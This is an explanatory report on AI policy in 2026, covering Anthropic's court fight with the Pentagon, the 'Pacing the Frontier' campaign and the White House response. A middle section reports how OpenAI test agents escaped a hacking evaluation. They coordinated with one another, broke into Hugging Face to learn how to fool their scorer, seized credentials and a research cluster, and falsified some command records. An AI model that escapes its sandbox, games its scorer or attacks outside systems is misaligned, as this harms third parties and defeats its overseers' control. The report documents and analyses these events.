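Others in the national-security camp defended Anthropic. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven, wrote that he sympathized more with Anthropic's position than he had with Google's in 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from retired senior officers and former national-security officials. The Institute for Progress, which wants tight controls on chip sales to China, joined another, as did Dean Ball, who had worked on Trump's AI Action Plan. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group that had opposed California's SB 53, also supported Anthropic.

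Hegseth treated Anthropic as an opponent because it claimed a right to set limits on what it sold, not because it objected to supplying the American military with AI. The company had put its models on classified networks before any other frontier company. By its own account, it had also given up several hundred million dollars by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. It was more hawkish on China than the White House, which was allowing Nvidia to sell chips there.

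### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. It argued in both that he had exceeded his authority, punished it for its speech and given it no fair chance to respond.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
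| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions or other manipulation |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspends the ban and the designation | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
| Final ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |

Lin wrote in March that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The appeals judges gave more weight to the war with Iran. They balanced the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a conflict.

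In August, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the punishment, and the government then had to show that it would have done the same without the criticism. The government's lawyers said Anthropic's refusal of the contract term was reason enough, but Lin answered that the same restrictions had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

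She also found that Anthropic had received no notice or chance to reply before the ban. She read the law's definition as aimed at covert sabotage and found that the company did not fit it. The law required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he named none in his letters. Department rules assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

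The Pentagon's account of the danger also changed. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that this was impossible, and a week later Michael wrote only about the risk of a corrupted update. Lin did reject Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed its claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

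Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, reached the opposite conclusion about a different law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that he read "manipulate" to cover any change a supplier makes to how a product works, whatever the motive, so training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* adds that he cited past refusals of government requests and the uncertainty over the overseas operation. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage".

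The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem. In the case Lin describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The Pentagon and its contractors also test each new version of Claude Gov before using it. But such tests can miss refusals that appear only in rare conditions, a known weakness that strengthens Katsas's reasoning.

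The two statutes explain much of the conflict, but not the disagreement about free speech. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. The meeting of 24 February supports him, because Hegseth's threat depended on whether Anthropic accepted the term, and he did not ask it to keep quiet. Lin's reading better explains the scale of the response. A dispute over a military contract is no reason to stop the Treasury and the housing regulator from using Anthropic's products, or to announce the punishment on social media before anyone had written the justification. The refusal may have led to the exclusion from military systems, and anger at Anthropic's views to the rest.

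Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that under the decision any contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national-security threat. Katsas's reading is broad, since every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests and much alignment work consists of such training. The Secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work, but in this case the court accepted a thin record on both points.

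For now, the Pentagon and its contractors must keep Claude out of their military work, while Lin's order protects Anthropic from the wider ban. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) remarks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the government only had to win once. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, with support from the former CIA director Leon Panetta and others. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

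### Replacing Claude

On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the military's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Maven had moved months earlier. He also called it a mistake to have relied on one model, whoever made it (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Earlier in the year the Pentagon had signed agreements for classified work with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Musk's SpaceX, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

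Michael said that troops liked the newer ChatGPT models much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both, but he had a decision to defend and gave no measurements. An official told Vincent anonymously that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. The official blamed the government platform, which did not allow AI agents, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude is better either.

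The speed of the move shows that one supplier's refusal can achieve little once a customer has alternatives. Anthropic's limits now restrain the military only as far as its rivals keep similar ones. Several of them have said the military will not use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeated its three limits in July and supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. A law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought. It would also satisfy the government's main objection, because elected officials would have written it.

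Parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April the company briefed senior officials on Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Amodei met White House staff to discuss working together on it. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use the model. She notes in her ruling that the government offered no evidence explaining why it would seek such help from a company it considered an intolerable risk.

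## The call to slow AI development, July to September 2026

In July 2026, while Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon were still in court, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked another company. Until then, most people who wanted slower AI development had worked outside the leading laboratories. By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all publicly supported a slower pace.

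### The July incident

OpenAI tested how good several of its models were at hacking with ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Each agent was supposed to work alone on a sealed-off virtual computer, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

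Some of those tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on them worked out how to leave one another messages through an internal service they used to install software. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI software. They broke into servers, copied some private data and collected passwords and keys. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's alarms went off on 19 July, the day agents also gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI disclosed its role two days later.

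OpenAI then invited in two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Three investigators spent six days at the company and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that most of the agents had attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers, as early accounts had said. Within hours of making contact, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

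The agents also cooperated in ways nobody had intended. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others ended their own runs so that the group could see how the scorer reacted. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false records of commands, though all of these were small experiments. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people and were instead trying to deceive the scorer.

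This was the closest thing yet to a test of Bostrom's claim that agents with almost any goal will seek resources. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group, which fits his prediction well. The findings fit his claim that agents will try to survive less well, because individual agents gave up their runs. But Bostrom treated survival only as a means to a goal, and these agents had begun to pursue a shared goal.

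The incident also had ordinary causes. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, and that one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board in late May. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what that meant. The case therefore supports both those who blame careless engineering and those who fear misaligned AI. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and promised more monitoring, stricter isolation and "pacing capabilities when needed".

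OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. They did not assess its safeguards or the later attack on its own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, though they said they had noted any important removal. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

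### AI that helps to build AI

The incident alarmed people partly because companies were already using AI to develop AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic published research in June showing that Claude was writing the large majority of the code merged into the company's own software. Dario Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

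The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how fast research goes. Suppose writing code took 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI cut that to zero. The same work would then take 60 percent as long, a speed-up of about 1.7 times, and further improvement in coding could not add to that. To speed up research more, AI would also have to choose the experiments, interpret them and make better use of scarce computing power. The companies' own forecasts therefore matter more than the figure for code. Fist and Khan, who work on AI policy at the Institute for Progress, observe that the companies are racing to automate AI development while growing more worried about what will happen if they succeed.

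The agents at OpenAI also supplied some evidence. They split a research problem into parts, ran experiments on it for days and reached results that, according to METR, none of them could have reached alone. They were researching how to cheat, but the same abilities would help them with legitimate research.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI research might soon be automated, that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control, and that no company or country could risk slowing down alone. They wanted the US government to work with other countries on technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research.

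The signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that those he had talked to were worried about how the technology was advancing but did not want a pause. The tools they had in mind would let a neutral body check that every company was slowing down at the same time.

A copy of the list saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the 1,134, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to Willison. The signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta, Shengjia Zhao. Few people at the leading laboratories had signed the 2023 pause letter.

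Their reasons varied. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments they left on the website. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would design the tools themselves before the government stepped in. The two nonprofits that helped organise the statement, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had found wording that people with different views could accept. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, calls the statement the most important open letter in years and attributes its success to separating preparation from action.

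The companies could easily endorse it for the same reason. OpenAI and Anthropic both did, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need to pace" AI with White House officials. The companies also had a practical reason to want settled rules, because the Trump administration had restricted several new models over the previous two months with little explanation. Anthropic had suspended two of its models for weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6.

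### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, most recently on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. In posts on X, he accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). He also predicted that "superhuman systems that can hack anything" would acquire real power and resources (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026).

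His announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's value. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right, because he had worked on making models more capable and not on controlling them.

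According to OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic's alignment lead shared the concerns of Coxon, the researcher who resigned, and admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning such powerful systems with human values. The alignment lead nevertheless chose to stay and work on the problem. The two therefore disagreed mainly about whether a company without a solution should keep developing them.

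### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon resigned. He said he had changed his mind because AI research was accelerating and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He urged every company to act as if the attack had happened to it, since similar but less serious incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

He still thought a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little, but he no longer believed a company could deal with the risks by spending more on safety while capabilities grew at full speed. He now wanted time to study models that could deceive, cheat and hack. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his plan was for companies to use that time to run their operations more reliably, improve alignment, learn to interpret what happens inside a model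 and test models for longer.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside testers such as METR work permanently inside each frontier company. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
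2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Rivals who agree to hold back their products may break competition law, so Amodei asked for a waiver. He wanted the companies to start on voluntary standards while legislators worked on binding ones.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

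Amodei wrote that pacing meant companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. It did not mean halting training or technical progress, and he expected progress to still feel fast. In his November follow-up, he called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". By then, Anthropic had begun working with its embedded evaluators.

Amodei proposed both pressure on China and agreements with it. He wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of the country, protect American models from theft and stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible agreement with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. An intermediate level is a "speed limit" on self-improvement, which he modelled on the Cold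 War talks on limiting missiles. Satellites cannot detect self-improvement as they could missiles, and Amodei conceded that developers might get round limits on the resources they use.

The plan depends heavily on slowing China. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but researchers put the American lead at about six months. If American companies would reach a dangerous level of capability in 12 months at full speed, and Chinese companies in 18, an extra year would put the Americans at 24 months, half a year behind the Chinese. Export controls or an agreement would have to delay China by more than six months for America to keep any lead. Pacing might itself slow Chinese developers, because those who learn from American models by distillation would have less to learn from. Nobody has shown how large that effect would be.

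### What had changed since June

Amodei had published another long policy essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, only three months earlier. In it he dropped his earlier preference for laws that only required companies to be open about their safety work. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had shown that AI could threaten banks and infrastructure through hacking, and he thought binding rules like those for aircraft were now needed. He also covered jobs, medical approvals, surveillance and an alliance of democracies, but did not call for slower development.

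| | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Faster AI research and the attack on Hugging Face |
| What outsiders would check | Models above a threshold of computing power, in four areas of risk | Safety practices and training as well as finished models |
| What would hold a company back | A government power to block or reverse a release | Agreed limits on the speed of progress, with more time for safety before each advance |
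| Stronger measures | To prepare for later, if AI came to resemble nuclear material | To begin now |
| Authoritarian states | Deny them chips and build an alliance that they could join on its terms | Keep the chip controls, but also seek agreements with them |

The July incident exposed a gap in the June proposal. The model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a government that could only block releases would have had nothing to block. Other parts of the June plan, such as security standards and prompt incident reports, would have helped only a little. Evaluators who watched training might have asked about the message board in May.

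### What the other chief executives accepted

Sam Altman went furthest, writing on the day of the essay that he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace frontier development and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* adds that OpenAI had already paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was reportedly on hold.

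The next day Altman welcomed a federal framework but wrote that companies did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to begin. That removes an excuse for delay but does not address the hardest part of Amodei's plan. Without legal protection, each company can adopt better safety practices, but rivals can hardly promise one another to go slower. In those posts, Altman did not commit OpenAI to any particular speed or endorse Amodei's approach to China.

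Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", a statement that did not commit xAI to evaluators or a slower schedule. Demis Hassabis supported the plan's direction but wanted its details worked out, and he did not endorse a specific limit. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, backed independent auditors on the condition that open models could thrive and that a handful of companies did not end up in control.

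All four had therefore accepted less than Amodei proposed. The only firm promises were for embedded evaluators, the one measure a company could adopt without depending on its rivals. The other two steps needed government involvement, and President Trump and Beijing both dismissed the idea within days.

### The case for a ban

Some in the safety camp believe that developing superintelligence more slowly would still lead to disaster. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that an AI model is unlikely to end up with the goal its developers wanted. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the model's behaviour scores well, instead of writing its goals directly, and many different goals could produce the same scores. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system far more capable than people would pursue its goal at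 their expense, and that people would have no chance to correct the mistake.

The agents at OpenAI illustrate the early steps of this argument. OpenAI trained them to get high scores, and they pursued scores in ways it never wanted. The incident supports the conclusion less strongly, because OpenAI caught the agents, identified some of the causes and began changing its training. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence would not leave time to investigate.

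Pacing lets AI development continue unless evaluators find a problem. The prohibition that the Future of Life Institute called for in October 2025 would instead stop the development of superintelligence until those who want to build it have convinced scientists and the public.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have set out how an international halt might work. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while people kept using today's safe systems. The proposal centres on verification because the two countries do not trust each other. A cap on scale is easier to police than Amodei's speed limit because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. The cap would weaken as researchers learned to get more from the same chips, which helps explain why the proposal also restricts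 research. But research would be much harder for inspectors to detect.

The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, takes a position between the two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Amodei's November proposals but considers them too weak. His group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so a deal with China is probably essential. It wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that America is serious. If China refused to negotiate, the group would want America to resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

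Amodei replies to all of them that a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would forfeit great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The disagreement stems largely from different estimates of how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks a year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk, Lifland's group expects to need many more years, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that present methods can succeed at all. No experiment has yet produced an estimate they would all accept. Mowshowitz shares the doubts of Amodei's critics but supported the July statement, because a government would need much the same tools for checking on companies whether it wanted a ban or pacing.

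### Whether the warning was good for business

In early June, Anthropic had sent US regulators draft papers for a share sale, according to The Decoder, and it was preparing the sale when Amodei published his essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was talking of a potential market of $30 trillion. A leading company can gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead, and some readers saw Amodei's warning as marketing, as critics had in 2023.

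Telling investors in a fast-growing company that its products should improve more slowly is an odd way to raise its share price, because those investors are paying for growth. Nor would that motive explain Coxon, who gave up his shares. Altman's support is harder to explain. OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic, so it should have disliked a truce that kept the companies in their current positions. But it had already put a large training run on hold, and a general slowdown would mean that its competitors had to wait too.

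Karpf's better argument, which does not depend on Amodei's motives, is that nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself, because a company's moral concerns and its financial interests will eventually diverge. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) discusses Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the officials who work inside banks. Those officials have influence because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas METR cannot punish anyone.

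METR's own report supports his point. The investigators wrote that their work depends on good relations with the companies, and that while editing they had kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting them in. They stood by their conclusions, but unlike bank examiners, they need an invitation. Amodei could reply that he also wants laws that would let evaluators in without one, and that Anthropic admitted them before any law required it.

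Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. A delay would not by itself have made any model safer, but the sale brought new money to a company that spends heavily on computing. Some of it will serve customers and safety research, and some will train the more capable models whose arrival Amodei wants to slow.

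## The White House response and the fight over regulation, September to December 2026

On 13 September, reporters at President Trump's resort in Ireland asked him about Dario Amodei's call, published the day before, to slow AI development. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he answered. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that Trump accepted the idea of guardrails but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers he said would never arrive.

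### The arguments against a slowdown

Trump's remark sums up the race argument, that America leads China and would throw the lead away by slowing down. Amodei replies that the lead is big enough to give some of it up for precautions, and that the United States can hold China back in other ways. In November he asked Congress for three export-control bills, including the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. If the lead is about six months, a six-week delay at every American company would use up roughly a quarter of it. His answer therefore works for short delays, but the extra year or two he hoped for in September would require China to slow down too. Mowshowitz is less worried about China catching up, because he doubts that it would then push the frontier much further.

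Trump also dismissed the danger as invented. On 14 September he phoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and said "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. He wrote on social media that the people predicting disaster from AI had also predicted it from climate change. That description fits them badly, since they included the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

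Trump's own government had taken one of the dangers seriously in June. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, recalls that the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Officials had to use export-control law because no law on AI safety existed. The hoax charge is stronger against predictions of extinction, which no event has yet borne out.

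Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. American aviation companies came close in the 1920s. They thought the public would not fly without federal safety rules, so they lobbied for the ones Congress passed in 1926. Trump's question is also hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture, which David Sacks repeated that same weekend, because strict rules could not both ruin Anthropic and entrench it.

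Sacks argued more convincingly that companies could slow down without anyone's help. On 13 September he wrote that if their unreleased models frightened them, he supported their decision to be responsible, but he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He was right about what one company can do. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027. It wants to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment first, and will wait longer if that work is not done. But an agreement between rivals to slow down may break competition law, so companies do need permission for that. A company that slows down alone also loses customers to rivals that do not.

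Sacks also suspected a selfish motive, because AI companies "face massive product-liability exposure" if a product enables a damaging cyberattack. A company trying to escape that exposure would ask for a law that made compliance a defence in court. But in his November essay, Amodei says companies that fail to take reasonable care should remain liable even if they have obeyed every AI rule.

Huang dismisses the risks as overblown, and others who share his impatience see them as ordinary engineering problems. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), described the Hugging Face attack as the work of a system "that was directed to do something, and then did it". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued that the market, industry cooperation and work with the government could deal with the harms. He dismissed the fears that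 followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as a "doom loop", according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).

Thierer's description leaves out that OpenAI had told its agents to solve a test, each on its own, and not to break into another company. Still, Amodei agrees with more of this view than his critics acknowledge. He too believes that careful work can make the risks very small, which Mowshowitz calls the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. But he doubts that competing companies will do that work unless someone checks. On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings from engineers months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Treating safety as an engineering problem also doesn't rule out regulation, since governments regulate aircraft safety.

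Beijing objected for a different reason. Global Times, a newspaper under the Chinese Communist Party, saw Amodei's essay as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Alberto quotes it. This reading has some basis. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China while asking it to accept limits, and a country that is behind loses more from a limit that both sides observe. But some of the agreements he suggested, such as a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, would do little to hold China back. The two governments had also begun to cooperate in a small way. Amodei praised the White House for steps it took during a Chinese state visit in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This cooperation suggests that both governments thought an AI accident could be serious.

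### Effective altruists as the enemy

The administration's campaign soon shifted from disputing the argument to attacking the people making it. The Pentagon's research office, which Michael runs, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Another post read "No dooming", according to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the posts as casting effective altruists "as the enemy". Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", and Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

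Friendly media joined in, with the New York Post calling effective altruists "woke elitists" and globalists who believed in open borders. It then ran a story about MIRI president Nate Soares that covered his private life and barely discussed his work. Fred Turner, who studies media at Stanford, told Mother Jones that Trump habitually turns policy arguments into name-calling.

The memo that a Trump adviser circulated in the White House was more specific. Curi and Caputo quote its claim that the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The claim is exaggerated, but it describes real commitments. Some effective altruists give money to improve the lives of farmed shrimp, and Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk depends mostly on people who do not yet exist. But people can worry about AI agents that break into companies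 without holding those views, because the victims are alive now. The memo also lists abortion and veganism among its complaints without tying either to Amodei.

The motive was partly electoral. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. A senior official said White House staff had earlier advised against a meeting with the president because "Dario's a little too weird" for him. The government was divided, though. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had described Anthropic as back on good terms with the government after a "kerfuffle". Five days after Axios published the memo, Amodei met Trump at the White House.

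### Funding ties and evidence of a plan

Michael went further on Fox News, saying there was "no doubt this is a coordinated campaign to scare people". The fullest case for that claim is in The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded. It argues that effective altruists used the Hugging Face attack, the "Pacing the Frontier" statement and Coxon's resignation to build support for a slowdown that the government would impose. It names many financial and personal ties:

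- Page Hedley, a leader of Guidelight AI Standards, which helped organise the statement, had been a director of Longview Philanthropy. That charity received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund.
- Encode AI, the other organiser, receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, both of which Jaan Tallinn helped to found.
- METR, which investigated the attack, grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, who once shared a home with Amodei.
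- Redwood Research, the other investigator, counts Dustin Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving among its largest donors. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the investigation, used to work there and is married to Christiano.
- Anthropic ranks second among contributors to the campaign of Ted Lieu, the Democrat who introduced the first bill in response to the attack, and first for Jay Obernolte, a Republican who introduced another the same day.

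Other items on the newspaper's list are weak evidence. It treats an account on the Effective Altruism Forum as a sign of membership, though anyone can open one. It also counts a job at the Roots of Progress Institute, though the institute promotes faster technological progress.

Its evidence of planning concerns Coxon. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his resignation. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three people shared the post within 15 minutes, including Nathan Calvin of Encode AI and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. The timing shows that Coxon arranged his publicity in advance, as many people who resign in protest do, and suggests that a few sympathisers knew what was coming.

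Nothing similar connects the resignation to the other events. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced it, and OpenAI itself then chose METR and Redwood to investigate. Their report found little sign that the agents had set out to deceive people, a finding that would not help a scare campaign. The Stanford Review cites no message, witness or payment showing that anyone arranged the sequence.

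The funding ties don't show that there was a plan. For years a handful of donors paid for most independent work on AI safety, so most people qualified to investigate such an incident would have taken their money either way. The same method would also place OpenAI in the network, since Scribner notes that Coefficient Giving, under its former name, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

The ties matter more for future regulation. Hot Air's *Keep It All in the Family* (2026), a hostile commentary from a conservative site, argues that Amodei's plans for outside auditors would put his own associates in charge of the whole industry. If the government licensed evaluators now, many of the qualified candidates would have personal or financial links to Anthropic. That is a reason for strict conflict-of-interest rules or government-employed testers, even without proof of a conspiracy.

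### The White House Accord

The heads of leading technology companies met Trump at the White House on 29 September, and six of them signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Huang. Sam Altman was giving the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day. Microsoft, whose chief executive had backed independent auditors earlier in the month, did not sign.

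Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company commits itself to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
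2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the faults are put right.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It has no legal force. Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. The accord itself sets no penalty for a company that breaks it, but a company that advertised audits that never took place might still violate consumer-protection law,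 which forbids companies to deceive the public about their products.

The third layer resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators but is weaker, because the accord promises no employee-like access and the auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended, not whether it should train the model at all. The fourth layer depends on directors being able to stand up to management. That is doubtful at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, and at Anthropic, where the founders control a majority on most matters. None of the four layers limits the speed of development.

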